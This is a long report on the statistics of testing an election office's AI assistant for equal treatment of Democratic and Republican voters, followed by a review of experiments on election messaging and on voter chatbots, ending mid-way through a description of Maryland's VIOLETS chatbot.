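The value of ρ matters a great deal, and the 0.1 used here is invented. *How Many Sources, Not Just How Many Problems* (Qiu, 2026) estimated ρ for two real tests of language models. It was 0.74 for maths problems made from a template by changing details, but only 0.037 for programming tasks from the same software project. When Qiu drew 100 maths problems from 10 templates instead of 100 templates, the typical error in the score rose from 2.7 to 9.2 points. Intervals meant to contain the true score 95% of the time did so only 51% of the time when they ignored the grouping.

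Qiu's remedy is to plan with an estimate of ρ from a pilot or earlier results. An office could use its spring test to plan the autumn one. It should not estimate ρ from only a handful of topics, because ten topics give little information about how much topics differ, however many questions each contains.

Translations count as grouped questions too. *Adding Error Bars to Evals* (Miller, 2024) reports that, for a maths test with the same questions in several languages, grouping each question with its translations nearly doubled the standard error, from 0.86 to 1.62 points. Grouping tripled the standard error for a reading comprehension test.

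The sample test set has 60 procedural questions, each in three wordings and two languages, which gives 360 party pairs, six per question. Even with ρ at 0.1, which is probably too low for rewordings of one question, the interval would extend about 2.5 points on each side, so even a perfect tie between the parties would fail at a 2-point margin. The set is good for finding faults, but the office would need about 290 procedural questions to support a claim of equivalence.

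### Repeated runs of one prompt

Sending 100 pairs ten times each provides less evidence than sending 1,000 different pairs. If the assistant gives the same answer every time, ρ is 1, the design effect is 10, and the office has only 100 independent pieces of evidence. Answers usually vary a little, so repetition helps somewhat. In one of Miller's examples, asking each question twice removes a third of the variance and asking four times removes half, but repetition can never remove more than two thirds because the rest comes from the choice of questions. Wording causes most of the variation in political answers, so ten different wordings provide more evidence than ten repeats, and ten different questions provide even more.

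The number of prompts in a company's announcement can therefore overstate the amount of evidence. Anthropic's web-search test had over 600 prompts, but these were about 200 questions in three variations each, so they provide as much evidence as somewhere between about 200 and 600 independent questions.

### Errors that more questions can't remove

A narrow confidence interval accounts only for random variation in which questions are chosen. Messing (2026) measured other sources of variation in *Hidden Measurement Error in LLM Pipelines Distorts Annotation, Evaluation, and Benchmarking*. In a safety test graded by three judge models, the choice of judge accounted for 43.8% of the variance in scores. The usual standard errors were 53% to 70% too small in the safety and ideology tests, and adding more questions doesn't fix that. Using three judges and three versions of the prompt cut the error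 in the safety test by about half, at nine times the cost of the simplest design. Using five versions and eight repeats reduced the error by only another 5%, at 120 times the cost of the simplest design.

A slanted judge is worse than a noisy one because it can hide a slant completely, even in a test of a million pairs. The judge in the earlier example caught 90% of the faults against Democrats and 70% of those against Republicans. If 3.5% of the replies to Democrats and 4.5% of those to Republicans are faulty, it flags 3.15% on each side, and the one-point gap disappears. *Noisy but Valid* (2026) describes a way to adjust a pass mark for a judge's mistakes, using a small set of replies that people have graded. An office would have to make the adjustment separately for each party. Procedural questions with an answer key largely avoid this problem.

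### Slants that cancel out

An assistant can also pass because it is unfair in two directions. Suppose half of the 1,000 pairs concern mail voting and half concern voting in person:

| Subject | Pairs | Right only for A | Right only for B | Difference, points |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Mail voting | 500 | 27 | 2 | +5.0 |
| Voting in person | 500 | 3 | 22 | −3.8 |
| Total | 1,000 | 30 | 24 | +0.6 |

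The total is still 0.6 points, which passed before. But side A's better answers about mail ballots don't help someone on side A who gets a wrong answer about a polling place.

Differences often cancel out like this in real results. Singh compared compressed language models with their originals in 1,707 public test results. The two models had exactly the same score in 145 of them, but in 128 of those they were right on different questions. Political tests have the same problem. The overall rate for the models that Amayuelas and colleagues tested hides that they were even-handed in only 60% to 75% of pairs on their three worst topics.

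*PowerBench* (2026), a test of bias in how models handle requests that would shift power, stops opposite biases from cancelling by also calculating an unsigned bias, |(b − c)/(b + c)|, where b and c are the numbers of uneven pairs in each direction. For the two subjects above, this gives 0.86 and 0.76, compared with 0.11 for the total. But this measure is almost never zero, even for a fair assistant. With three uneven pairs, it can't be lower than 0.33. So the office has to compare it with what chance would produce, and should publish the counts for each subject next to it.

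### Testing many topics

Testing many topics separately makes a false alarm likely. If an office checks 20 topics and accepts a 5% risk of a false alarm on each, the chance of at least one is 1 − 0.95²⁰, or 64%, even if the assistant is perfectly fair. A hostile newspaper could run the same 20 checks and publish only the worst result.

Holm's correction reduces the risk of mistaking chance differences for slant when the office tests 20 topics. The office ranks the topics from smallest to largest p-value, the probability that chance alone would produce a difference at least as large. It compares the smallest p-value with 0.05/20, or 0.0025, the next with 0.05/19, and so on, stopping at the first p-value above its threshold. Only the topics before that point count as slanted. The correction also makes real slant harder to detect, so an editor should still read the replies on any topic that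 narrowly missed its threshold.

A claim that the assistant is fair on every topic needs no correction for multiple tests, because the assistant must pass on every topic, and a slanted one would have to pass by luck on all its slanted topics at once. But even a fair assistant may fail. With five broad subjects and an 80% chance of passing on each, it has only a 33% chance of passing on all five. Raising that to 80% takes about 1,800 separate pairs per subject at a limit of 2 points. Most offices would do better to set a 2-point limit for the total and a wider one, perhaps 5 points, for each subject. About 290 pairs per subject would then be enough.

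### Failures too rare to see

Some failures, such as telling a voter the wrong election day, are so serious that the average hardly matters. Suppose the office tests for this 1,000 times and never sees it. If the true rate were 0.3%, 1,000 tests would still show no failures about 5% of the time (0.997¹⁰⁰⁰ ≈ 0.0496). So the office can rule out rates above roughly 0.3% with about 95% confidence, but it can't rule out lower rates. Doctors know this as the rule of three. After n tests without a failure, the upper limit on the failure rate is about 3/n.

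In 200,000 conversations, a rate of 0.3% is 600 bad answers. To rule out more than ten, the office would need 60,000 clean tests.

Anthropic reported in April that Claude Opus 4.7 responded appropriately to all 600 prompts in a test of its election policy. By the rule of three, that result is compatible with a failure rate of up to 0.5%. *Exploring the scientific underpinnings of investigating safety signals*, a guide to drug safety, notes that the rule also applies to subgroups. The test had 300 legitimate requests and 300 harmful ones, so the result for legitimate requests is compatible with a failure rate of up to 1%.

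The rule assumes that the tests are independent and resemble what voters ask. If the 1,000 tests were 100 prompts run ten times each, the limit could be as weak as 3%, or 6,000 bad answers. For this kind of failure, more testing soon stops being the best use of money, because it is cheaper to have the software copy the election date from a checked record so that the model never writes it.

### Who sets the limit, and when

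Everything above depends on the 2-point limit, which doesn't come from a formula. Tomek, Caldwell and Eisner (2026), in *Beyond “Non-Significant” Results*, advise choosing the limit by asking what difference would change a decision, and justifying it openly. For researchers with no other guide, Lakens suggests using the smallest difference their sample can reliably test. An election office shouldn't do this, because running a smaller test would let it set a looser limit on slant.

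Setting the limit before seeing the results matters as much as choosing its size. Singh examined 16 published claims that a compressed model was as good as the original, and none had stated a limit in advance. Someone who has already seen an interval of −1.1 to 2.3 points can find reasons to choose a limit of 2.5, which the result would meet. The grading rules need to be set at the same time as the limit because they can also change the result. In one of Singh's checks, changing how software extracted the final answer from the same model text moved the score from 23.2% to 56.6%.

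The vendor and the office both gain from a wide limit, so it is better for a cross-party panel to set it. The office should publish the panel's decision before testing begins. A party that expects to lose may insist on a limit so tight that no assistant could pass. If the panel can't agree, the office can report the result against both proposed limits, much as *The Blindness of Document-Level Translation Evaluation* (2026) justified a limit of 3 points on a 100-point scale and also gave results for 5 and 7.

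The panel could start by estimating how many votes a gap in accuracy might affect. Kris Mayes won Arizona's 2022 race for attorney general by 280 votes. Suppose an assistant has 200,000 conversations, half with each side's voters. If its error rate is 2 percentage points higher for one side, that side gets 2,000 more wrong answers. If one in ten of those led to a lost vote, which is a guess and probably a high one, that side would lose 200 more votes than the other, uncomfortably close to Mayes's margin.

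So a limit of 2 points is defensible for a measure that includes small faults, such as a missing link or an incomplete list of accepted documents, but not for errors that can stop someone voting. A limit of 0.2 points for those errors would reduce the 200 votes to 20, but testing it would take about 116,000 pairs at the disagreement rate in the worked case. If only 0.5% of pairs came out uneven, about 10,700 would be enough. In practice, an office meets a tight limit by removing errors, and it should correct every error it finds that could stop someone voting, whether or not the average is within the limit.

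### Putting the result in a sentence

Few voters will know what a 90% interval is, but they can count. For the grouped test that failed, the office could write:

> We asked 1,000 pairs of matching questions on 100 topics. In 30 pairs only the Democrat got a correct answer, and in 24 only the Republican did. Allowing for chance, the true gap could be as large as 2.3 in 100. That is more than the limit of 2 in 100 that our panel set on March 2, so we have not yet shown equal treatment.

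A reader with the list of replies can check the 30 and the 24 by hand, and a statistician can check the 2.3. The office can use the same sentence to report a pass by changing the numbers and the ending. The claim "Our assistant is unbiased" would not work, because nobody could say what would prove it wrong.

The office also has to say which questions its claim covers. NIST's *New Report* (2026), from the US standards agency, separates a model's accuracy on the fixed questions in a test from its accuracy on all similar questions, which needs a wider interval. The second matters more to voters, who will ask their own questions. The intervals here are the wider kind, but they are valid only if the test questions are a fair sample of what voters ask. An office that wrote all 1,000 questions itself can claim equal treatment on those questions, but not much more.

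## What raises trust in elections among supporters of different parties

Voters can still doubt the count when an election office passes its own test of equal treatment. Election officials have tried for several years to persuade these voters with videos, posters and mailings, and researchers have tested many of these messages in randomised experiments. The experiments mostly measure trust in vote counting, not belief that an office or its assistant is neutral, but they are still useful to an office writing answers for supporters of both parties.

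### One message about Maricopa County

During the 2022 election, Stephen Richer, the Republican recorder of Maricopa County, Arizona, explained in a Phoenix television news interview how the county protects its elections. For *How Research–Practice Partnerships Can Strengthen Experiments Designed to Build Trust*, Boudreau, Gaudette and colleagues (2026) later had him record an advertisement in a studio, using almost the same words, similar clothes and similar footage behind him. In October 2024, they showed each of 4,538 Americans the interview, the advertisement or a car commercial.

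On a scale from 1 to 4, trust in Maricopa's vote count was 0.271 points higher among people who saw the interview, and 0.267 points higher among people who saw the advertisement, than among those who saw the car commercial. An office without an advertising budget therefore seems to lose nothing by relying on local news, if voters see the interview. Neither version made people more likely to say they would vote, and trust in elections elsewhere hardly changed.

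Responses differed little by party. Independents responded slightly more than Democrats or Republicans, but only one of these gaps was statistically significant. The experiment could have missed a moderate gap, because detecting a difference between two parties takes about four times as many people as detecting an average effect of the same size.

*Can Official Messaging on Trust in Elections Break Through Partisan Polarization?* (Gaudette, Hill and colleagues, 2025) found similar results with other officials. The study surveyed 8,338 people just after the 2022 midterms, in a national sample and in Colorado, Georgia, Texas and Los Angeles County. In the four local samples, a short official video raised trust in the viewer's own state elections by an average of 0.12 points. The increase ranged from 0.07 in Los Angeles to 0.21 in Texas. The average increase was about a fifth of the gap between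 Democrats and Republicans. Trust in other states' elections rose by only 0.04 points.

In a second experiment, people in all five samples, including the national one, saw either an advertisement or a message from Virginia or Maricopa County. The official messages raised trust in other states' elections about six times as much as trust in elections in the viewer's own state. This makes it less likely that people were just giving the answers they thought the researchers wanted, which should have raised trust everywhere. Republicans responded at least as much as Democrats on all five measures, though none of the differences was significant.

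### A few facts about safeguards

In a July 2024 study of 1,515 people in 12 counties, Boudreau and colleagues tested material that San Francisco Bay Area election officials were about to release. One video about Contra Costa County presented a few safeguards, such as comparing signatures and confirming that voters are eligible. Another quickly listed 48. Compared with a car commercial, the short list raised trust in the county's count by 0.17 points and the long one by 0.08, and the difference between the two was statistically significant. An assistant could likewise name two or three safeguards relevant to the question and offer the full list.

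Three posters had no detectable effect, and the officials scaled back their use. But the results don't rule out an effect from posters. Each poster estimate had a standard error of 0.04 points, so a true effect of nearly 0.1, larger than that of the 48-step video, is still possible. The two formats were also tested with different questions, since the researchers asked about trust in the whole Bay Area after the posters and in Contra Costa after the videos.

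Factual messages may also work slightly better than emotional ones. In the national experiment by Gaudette and colleagues, the Maricopa video explained procedures, while the Virginia video appealed to American identity and contained little information. The two had about the same effect on trust. The Maricopa video reduced belief in fraud more, but the evidence for that difference was weak.

Prebunking means giving people accurate information before they meet a false claim. Many officials put a warning before that information. In *Prebunking and credible source corrections increase election credibility*, Carey, Fogarty and colleagues (2025) tested whether the warning helps. In January 2023 they gave 2,030 Americans either unrelated articles or articles about election safeguards. Half of those who read about safeguards also read a warning that "politically-motivated groups" were using misleading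 tactics to sow distrust.

| Share who believed false claims about elections, on average | Everyone | Republicans |
|---|---|---|
| Unrelated articles | 19.5% | 41.3% |
| Safeguards with the warning | 12.3% | 24.4% |
| Safeguards without the warning | 10.6% | 19.7% |

The facts did most of the work, and the warning made them less effective among Republicans. Brian Fogarty, one of the researchers, said in the Lucy Institute's *‘Prebunking’ false election claims may boost trust in elections* that people who hear they might be misled can become more sceptical of the message itself. An election assistant should therefore leave out phrases such as "beware of misinformation" and go straight to how the county checks ballots. (Linegar, Sinclair and colleagues (2026) have tested prebunking by chatbot.)

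Better knowledge did not always increase confidence much. In the same experiment, 86.8% of people were confident in the 2022 election whether they saw unrelated articles or the safeguards alone, although more detailed measures detected small improvements in beliefs about fraud and in confidence in the next election. Correcting a single rumour may do even less. Carey (2024) studied whether people who accept a specific correction also revise their wider beliefs. In research on Arizona's 2022 race for governor, corrections reduced belief in the specific false claims but did not change general confidence in elections.

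A much longer treatment had a larger effect in *Accurate Information Can Substantially and Durably Increase Republicans' Beliefs in Election Integrity* (Stagnaro, Amsalem and colleagues, 2026). The study recruited 871 conservative Republicans in the last four days before the 2024 election. Half worked through about 24 short lessons on elections, and the other half studied the three branches of government. Both groups could ask an AI tutor for help and earned bonuses for correct quiz answers, but not for changing their opinions. The lessons on elections debunked false claims from both parties, including the Democratic claim that Trump's campaign worked with Russia to alter vote tallies in 2016.

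General trust in elections was 9.6 points higher on a 100-point scale in the group that had studied elections. Among people who had started below the midpoint, the difference was 14.7 points. People who did better on the final quiz gained more trust, but only if they had studied elections, which suggests that the facts mattered.

This is good evidence that Republicans can be persuaded about elections. It is weaker evidence of what an election office can achieve, because participants earned $8.85 on average and people who did not want a long study had already dropped out. A voter who opens an assistant to ask about a drop box won't complete 24 lessons. There is also no matching result for Democrats, who may be the more distrustful party after the next election they lose.

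### Who delivers the message

Election officials start with an advantage as messengers. When Gaudette and colleagues asked a national sample whom they trusted to judge the fairness of elections, 50.4% chose state and local election officials. Local television news got 28.6%, Fox News 22.8%, CNN 22.0% and leaders of the person's own party 17.3%. Almost half did not choose election officials, even though people could choose several answers.

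State branding may also raise trust. The federal Election Assistance Commission made a video about election safeguards that states could reissue with their own name and map. Boudreau and colleagues showed 3,551 people either the federal version or one from California, Idaho or Iowa. The state version raised trust in that state's elections by 0.16 points more than the federal one. Residents of the state did not respond more strongly than other people.

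The result supports the researchers' recommendation to tailor messages to a place. It is less clear that people trusted the state more as a messenger, because a video about Idaho gave viewers a more direct reason to trust Idaho's count than a video about the whole country did. Either way, an assistant should write "in this county, staff compare the signatures", if that is true, rather than describe how American elections work in general.

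People who distrust an election may be more willing to accept its result when members of their own party defend it. Carey and colleagues tested this on 3,772 Americans shortly before the 2022 midterms. Some read articles about Republican judges, governors and Trump's attorney general rejecting claims of fraud in 2020. Others read a warning and facts about election security from a federal agency. Among Republicans, 32.5% of those who read unrelated articles said that Joe Biden was the rightful winner, compared with 38.5% of those who read the facts and 43.8% of those who read about fellow Republicans.

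The result was different in Brazil, where Jair Bolsonaro had lost the 2022 presidential election after claiming that voting machines were insecure. The researchers showed 2,949 Brazilians statements by Bolsonaro's allies accepting the result, facts from the electoral court, or unrelated articles. Among the third of participants who felt warmest towards Bolsonaro, 20.0% of those who read unrelated articles were confident in the election, compared with 28.5% of those who read the allies' statements and 28.2% of those who read the facts. Across the whole sample, the facts did better than the allies' statements on four of six measures of confidence and belief in fraud.

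In both countries, the effects were often larger among supporters of the losing candidate. That is encouraging, but many other people's ratings could not go any higher. In the American study, 46% of participants had already given the 2020 vote count the highest possible rating.

Evidence is mixed on whether statements by Republican politicians raise trust in elections. One experiment that Gaudette and colleagues review found that Republicans became more trusting after party leaders affirmed the 2020 result, while another found no effect from messages by Mitch McConnell and Arnold Schwarzenegger. A politician who contradicts the party may lose credibility with its supporters. Facts about procedure avoid this problem and stay useful after the politician leaves office.

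Small cues about the sender can also matter. In *Trust In Elections*, Brown, Jordan and colleagues (2022) held five focus groups about messages from election offices. Participants liked officials who seemed relatable or local, believed politicians only if they were from their own party, and saw "I Voted" stickers as partisan unless they had equal amounts of red and blue. The hashtag "#TrustedInfo" lowered trust unless people knew the sender and shared the sender's party. The groups were small and mostly white and female. The researchers recruited them through election offices' social media, so probably few participants were deeply distrustful.

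The team then tested four messages in a survey of about 5,500 people. Three presented officials as neighbours, as rule followers or as experienced professionals, and the fourth presented voting as a civic duty. Boudreau and colleagues cite the later article, *Restoring Trust in US Elections through Effective Election Administrator Messaging* (Brown, Hale and colleagues, 2024), among several as promising evidence that officials' messages can build trust.

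Information about who staffs an election can also affect trust. *Inspiring Confidence and Easing Insecurity in the Pre-election period* (Espinoza, 2025) found that people expected less fraud after reading that officials were recruiting military veterans as election workers.

### Procedures people can inspect

Many voters don't know about election safeguards that they say would make them more confident. In a national survey described by Gaudette and colleagues, only 15% knew that officials verified signatures, but 64% said they would be more confident if they knew this was happening. Similarly, 41% knew that voting machines were tested before an election, and 74% said knowing this would make them more confident. People are poor at predicting their own reactions, so the 64% and 74% figures are probably too high, but an assistant can easily tell voters about these safeguards.

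Oversight by both parties is particularly appealing because sceptics don't have to trust the official in charge. As Jennifer Gaudette explained in the Niskanen Center's *Can we improve trust in elections if the losers don’t concede?*, observers from either side can speak up if they see fraud. Cao and Athey (2024), in *Voter Confidence and Electoral Participation*, tested a message that such oversight prevents either party from altering the outcome alone. In the test, on about 14,000 registered voters in the two weeks before the 2022 midterms, the message raised the share who fully trusted the results by about 5 percentage points, with similar effects across parties.

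About 12% of the people assigned to the message did not finish the survey, compared with under 1% of the others. If the most distrustful people dropped out, the message would look more effective than it was. The researchers calculated how much this could distort the result and still found an increase in trust.

Audits give stronger evidence than an official's assurance because someone has checked ballots against the reported count. An earlier study by some of the same researchers found that one-page reports about a particular safeguard raised trust. This suggests that written explanations can raise trust, which matters for an assistant. Tours of election facilities have also looked promising, but people who sign up for a tour may be more open to persuasion than those who don't.

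When a normal procedure looks suspicious, explaining it in advance can protect trust. *Voters distrust delayed election results, but a prebunking message inoculates against distrust* (Lockhart, Gaudette and colleagues, 2024) reports a study of nearly 10,000 Americans in which news of a slow count lowered trust, but an explanatory video shown beforehand offset the loss. An assistant in a state that counts late mail ballots should explain the delay before election night.

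These experiments randomised messages about oversight but didn't change the oversight itself. They show that people respond to hearing that both parties watch the count, but not how much trust a county would gain by inviting more observers or publishing its audit records. They also can't show how long a county's message would keep working if a reporter found that the observers had never been allowed near the ballots.

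### How quickly the effects fade

In *Counter-framing and persistence of election messaging on trust in American elections*, Boudreau, Gaudette and colleagues showed people either the federal security video, a video of Donald Trump alleging fraud, or both in that order. Trust rose among people who saw the security video, even if they saw Trump's video straight afterwards, and fell among those who saw only Trump's. A week later, the researchers could detect none of these effects.

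| Message | Soon after | Later |
|---|---|---|
| One federal security video | Higher trust | No detectable effect after a week |
| Republicans affirming the 2020 result | More acceptance of Biden's win | Mostly undetectable after one to three months |
| Security facts with a warning | More confidence, less belief in fraud | Still less belief in fraud in December |
| About 24 lessons for Republicans | 9.6 points more general trust | 3.6 points more after two weeks |

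In the second and third rows, Carey and colleagues could not show that the later effects were smaller than the first, because fewer people answered the later surveys and the estimates were less precise. In the last row, Stagnaro and colleagues assumed that anyone who did not return had gone back to their original level of trust, so 3.6 points may be slightly too low. Trump had also won in the meantime, but that affected both groups.

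A single reassuring answer in September will therefore probably do little for a voter's confidence in November. An assistant can explain again whenever the voter has another question, but it is unknown whether the effects of repeated explanations accumulate. An election office that sent explanations unprompted could also look like it was campaigning.

### What happened in Houston

Unlike participants in a survey experiment, voters in a real campaign can delete a text or skip an advertisement. According to Scimex's *For sceptical US conservatives, public information campaigns did not increase trust*, Thad Kousser and colleagues studied a campaign aimed at about 148,000 voters around Houston whom a machine-learning model had identified as conservatives likely to distrust election administration. From late September 2024 until just before the election, roughly half of these voters received online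 videos, texts, television spots, display advertisements and postcards about how officials enforce Texas election law.

The campaign did not raise turnout or general confidence in elections, or reduce the belief that non-citizens vote illegally. It may have slightly raised trust in voting by mail. The researchers had turnout records for everyone, but measured trust among only about 6,400 people, a month after the campaign began.

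This result is the most important reason to doubt that the survey effects carry over to real life. Many people may never have paid attention to the material, or may have forgotten it by the time of the interview. These voters may also have been harder to persuade than ordinary Republicans, though distrustful people did respond in several of the surveys. *Can Addressing Integrity Concerns about Mail Balloting Increase Turnout?* (Biggers, Elder and colleagues, 2022) reports an earlier field experiment in which information about the protections on mail ballots also failed to raise turnout, although it offers little evidence on trust itself.

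An assistant falls somewhere between these settings. Someone who types "How do I know my ballot counted?" is paying attention, as survey participants do. But the voters in the Houston experiment did not ask for information, and people like them may never open an official assistant. In *Communicating with Voters to Build Trust in the U.S. Election System*, Bergeron-Boutin, Clayton and colleagues (2023) warned that little was known about how messages and reforms affect trust in practice. They urged officials to run randomised trials with researchers, advice that looks even better after the Houston experiment.

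### Trusting the count and trusting the sender

None of these experiments shows that a message makes its sender look neutral. A Republican who learns from a Democratic secretary of state's assistant that both parties watch the count might trust the count more and still think the assistant favours Democrats. A voter may also think the clerk is fair but believe that hackers changed the totals.

To learn whether the assistant's answers raise trust, an office has to measure trust in elections and trust in the assistant separately. It could recruit voters from each party, have them ask the assistant about election integrity, and randomly give them one of two accurate answers. One might name three local safeguards, and the other might also link to the audit records and explain how to watch the count. A week later, the office would ask whether votes in the county are counted as voters intend, and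 whether the assistant treats supporters of both parties equally. Because the answers are assigned at random, the office would not mistake the effect of a candidate's victory during that week for an effect of the wording.

Such a test needs more people than most offices would expect. If survey responses on a four-point scale have a standard deviation of 0.9, an 80% chance of detecting a difference of 0.1 points requires about 1,270 people from each party for each answer being compared. Asking the same survey questions beforehand would reduce that to about 550, if earlier responses predict later ones as well as they did in the Contra Costa experiment. A small county would have to share the work with others or settle for detecting only large effects.

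### Whether building trust takes a side

Some people will object that persuading voters to trust elections is itself partisan. Stagnaro and colleagues describe doubt about elections as a core part of Republican identity in recent years, so a campaign to reduce that doubt is aimed mostly at one party's supporters. It may also contradict a candidate on the ballot. If a challenger for secretary of state says officials rigged the last count, and the incumbent spends public money in October telling voters the count was secure, the message helps the incumbent whether or not it is true.

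Some evidence also points to unequal effects on voting. In Cao and Athey's experiment, official records showed that turnout was about 1.4 percentage points lower among people assigned to the message on two-party oversight. The drop was concentrated among Republicans, 72.8% of whom voted, compared with 75.4% of Republicans in the control group. Among other voters, it was close to zero after statistical adjustment. The researchers suggest that some moderate Republicans felt less need to vote once they worried less about the other side. *Election distrust mobilizes conservatives, while liberals participate regardless of trust* (Dolan, 2026) describes research that found a similar pattern in political activity other than voting.

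The uneven dropout is less of a problem for the turnout comparison, which includes nearly equal numbers from both groups. But the overall drop in turnout was only about twice its standard error, and the Houston campaign reported no such drop. The result gives an office reason to check turnout by party when it tests a message, but does not yet justify a decision to stop explaining how it counts votes.

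The best reply to the objection is that distrust shifts to whichever party has just lost, so that party's supporters will find a clear explanation of how the count works useful. An office can make that reply more credible by publishing the same explanations all year, attributing them to the law instead of the official, and correcting false claims from both parties. It should also avoid any wording about "politically motivated groups", which did not help in the experiments.

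That reply works only if the office is trying to inform people. A persuasive video might raise trust in a badly run election as easily as in a well-run one, and none of these studies tested that. If an audit finds that a county miscounted 400 ballots, trust in the county ought to fall for a while, and an assistant that kept everyone confident would be misleading them. An office should therefore judge its answers mainly by whether voters of each party can tell true statements about its procedures from false ones after reading them, which Carey and colleagues measured. It can report changes in trust alongside that result, but it should not reward staff or a vendor for raising trust.

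## Whether voters of different parties trust an AI assistant

Several research teams have had voters use an election chatbot and then measured what they thought of it, what they learned, or what they believed about elections. Participants mostly trusted the chatbots, but researchers know much less about whether Democrats and Republicans trust them equally. The researchers also built or configured most of the chatbots themselves, so participants rarely had to decide whether to trust one from an elected official's office.

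### How people rate the chatbots they try

During the 2024 election, a Stanford-led team built an AI voter guide on data from Ballotpedia. Stanford Impact Labs' *Leveraging AI to Inform American Voters* describes an experiment with 2,474 eligible voters in California and Texas. Some used the guide, and the others used their preferred source of election information. People who used the guide rated it as accurate, trustworthy and unbiased. Compared with the other group, they also reported a stronger intention to vote and less hostility towards the opposing party, and they chose candidates who more closely matched their policy preferences.

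It is hard to say what caused these benefits, because people who used the guide and people who preferred cable news got different information in different forms. The same facts might have reduced hostility just as much in print.

The published summaries don't include effect sizes or ratings by party, so the averages may hide a gap between Democrats and Republicans. *A nonpartisan source-grounded AI voter guide is perceived as trustworthy* (2026), a short account of the study, also reports that many US adults in a national survey were open to using AI for voter information, though concerns about accuracy and bias persisted.

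The team next plans to test VoteMate, a nonprofit's assistant that answers questions about the voter's actual ballot. The team also plans to compare it with leading general models on accuracy, neutrality and the kinds of election questions each will answer. Because the team includes a Ballotpedia director and VoteMate's chief executive, it would be valuable for people with no stake in either organization to repeat the research.

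People can also rate an assistant highly for weak reasons. *Learn, Explore and Reflect by Chatting* (2025) asked users of a chatbot that compares political parties whether it had been balanced. Most thought so, although 9.9% felt it showed certain parties somewhat more positively and 1.6% much more positively. In interviews, people said they trusted it largely for its professional tone and plausible recommendations. One interviewee, who disliked AI and had never used a language model, accepted the recommendations until someone mentioned that they might be inaccurate. A slanted chatbot can sound just as professional, so an election office shouldn't treat such trust as evidence of neutrality.

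A better check is whether using the tool changes people's opinions of the parties. The chatbot in *Chatbot-Driven Voting Aid Applications Increase Knowledge about Party Positions* (2025) taught users where parties stood without changing their opinions of those parties. An election office could ask a sample of voters to rate both parties before and after using its assistant. If the assistant covers only procedure, a shift towards one party would be a reason to reread its answers, even if no user noticed a slant.

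### What a chatbot adds to the official voter guide

Many election offices already publish a voter guide, so they need to know whether a chatbot helps voters more than the same text on a web page. *BallotBot* (Ash, Galletta and Opocher, 2025) tested this in California in October 2024. The BallotBot in this study is unrelated to Arizona's. It ran on a small OpenAI model and took its answers from the state's official 144-page voter guide, which contains an impartial analysis of each ballot measure and arguments from both sides.

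The researchers enrolled 1,463 Californians and assigned each one of three measures, on the minimum wage, rent control, or penalties for theft and drug crimes. Half got the chatbot and half the guide as a web page. Everyone answered five quiz questions with their source open, earning 20 cents for each correct answer. Answers to "basic" questions were on the first page or two of the guide's text on the measure, and answers to "in-depth" questions came later.

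| | Guide | Chatbot |
|---|---|---|
| Basic questions answered correctly | 82.1% | 81.2% |
| In-depth questions answered correctly | 75.7% | 89.4% |
| Time per basic question | 52.6 seconds | 58.1 seconds |
| Time per in-depth question | 67.6 seconds | 60.8 seconds |
| Went on to look at another ballot measure | 6.8% | 11.6% |

The difference on basic questions could easily be due to chance. The chatbot helped when the answer was deep in the document but slowed people down when it was near the top. An office whose voters mostly ask about one deadline might serve them better by putting the deadline in large type on its home page.

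People with the chatbot were also about half as likely to be overconfident on the in-depth questions, meaning sure of a wrong answer. Ash and colleagues conclude that the tool helped people judge their own performance. But wrong answers also fell by slightly more than half, so overconfidence may have fallen only because people had fewer wrong answers to be sure of.

To measure how much effort people felt the research took, the researchers asked how much they would want to be paid to answer one more question, using a bidding method that rewards honesty. The average was the same for both tools. Among people who had just seen their quiz score, those who had known little about their measure beforehand asked for about 47 cents with the guide and 6 cents less with the chatbot. Those without a college degree asked for 12 cents less with the chatbot, but there were only 123 of them. Among people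 who had not seen their score, the chatbot made no clear difference.

People also researched a question of their own, spending about 44 seconds on it with the chatbot and 25 with the guide, but they were no more likely to find an answer with the chatbot. The researchers take the extra time as a sign of engagement, but it could also mean that the chatbot was a slower way to look something up.

The gain in knowledge was gone a week later, when everyone took a similar quiz without either tool and the two groups scored the same. The chatbot had no clear effect on whether people said they voted or which way. The lack of a clear effect on which way they voted is welcome, because an official tool shouldn't push votes in either direction, but the estimates were imprecise. Ash and colleagues had planned for 2,400 participants, according to their entry in a trial registry.

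The experiment can't show whether the chatbot served both parties equally well. Democrats made up 54% of the participants and Republicans 17%, or about 250 people divided between the two tools.

### Election rumours, by chatbot and by article

In *AI-Authored Prebunking Against Election Rumors*, Linegar, Sinclair and colleagues (2026) studied 5,432 registered voters in the last two weeks before the 2024 election, enough to report results by party. The study covered two sets of rumours, one about non-citizens voting in Arizona and Nevada and the other about dead or impossibly old people on the voter rolls. Some participants discussed the facts about one set with a chatbot, and others read an article with the same content. A control group had a chat or read an article on another subject, such as making a plan to vote. Everyone then read two real news articles that promoted the rumours.

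The chatbot was more tightly controlled than most. One AI component classified each message, for example as a follow-up question or a sign of frustration. A second tracked the conversation's place in a fixed script, and a third wrote the reply from the article and from facts published by the federal cybersecurity agency.

On a scale from 0 to 10, people who had received the facts agreed with the rumours 0.32 points less than the control group did. A week later, after the election, the difference was still 0.20 points. Both times, they also agreed nearly half a point less with the other set of rumours, which the chatbot and article had not covered. The immediate effect was in the same direction among Democrats, independents and Republicans.

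These changes are small compared with the gap between the parties. Before the experiment, Republicans' average agreement with the rumours was about 7.0 and Democrats' about 2.5. Confidence in the national election rose by 0.16 points overall and by 0.25 among Republicans, who had started lowest. A week later, the researchers could no longer detect the overall gain, partly because Trump's victory had changed Republicans' confidence by several times as much.

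People did not become significantly more confident about their own ballot or their county's count. This is unsurprising because the rumours were about other places and national results, but it is another reason for a county to write about its own procedures.

The article reduced belief in the rumours about as well as the chatbot did. The chatbot's estimated effect on confidence in the election was larger, but only 624 people were assigned to the article format, so the study could have missed a modest advantage for either. An office with little money could reasonably start with a good page on each common rumour. Caltech describes a related experiment by the same team that supports this. More than 4,000 registered voters read an article endorsing one of five election myths, and a short AI-written article about the facts limited the damage to their confidence in elections. The effect held across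 party lines and was still measurable after a week.

Caltech also reports that articles written entirely by AI worked as well as those that humans had helped to revise, so the system could respond to new rumours without further human review. An election office should still have people review the articles, because it would be publishing them in its own name and readers can find an article convincing even when it contains an error.

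### VIOLETS in Maryland

These rumour experiments mainly measured beliefs about elections, which don't show whether people trusted the office or the tool. A trial planned in Maryland should provide more evidence about trust in the office. University of Maryland's *VIOLETS* (Voter Information from Official Local Election Trusted Sources) describes a chatbot for Montgomery County that takes its information only from the state and county boards of elections.

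The software divides the boards' web pages into short passages and converts each one into a list of numbers that represents its meaning. It does the same with a voter's question, finds the seven closest passages, and gives them to GPT-4o-mini, a small OpenAI model, to write the answer. Several safeguards apply:

- The software removes any link to a site that is not on an approved list.
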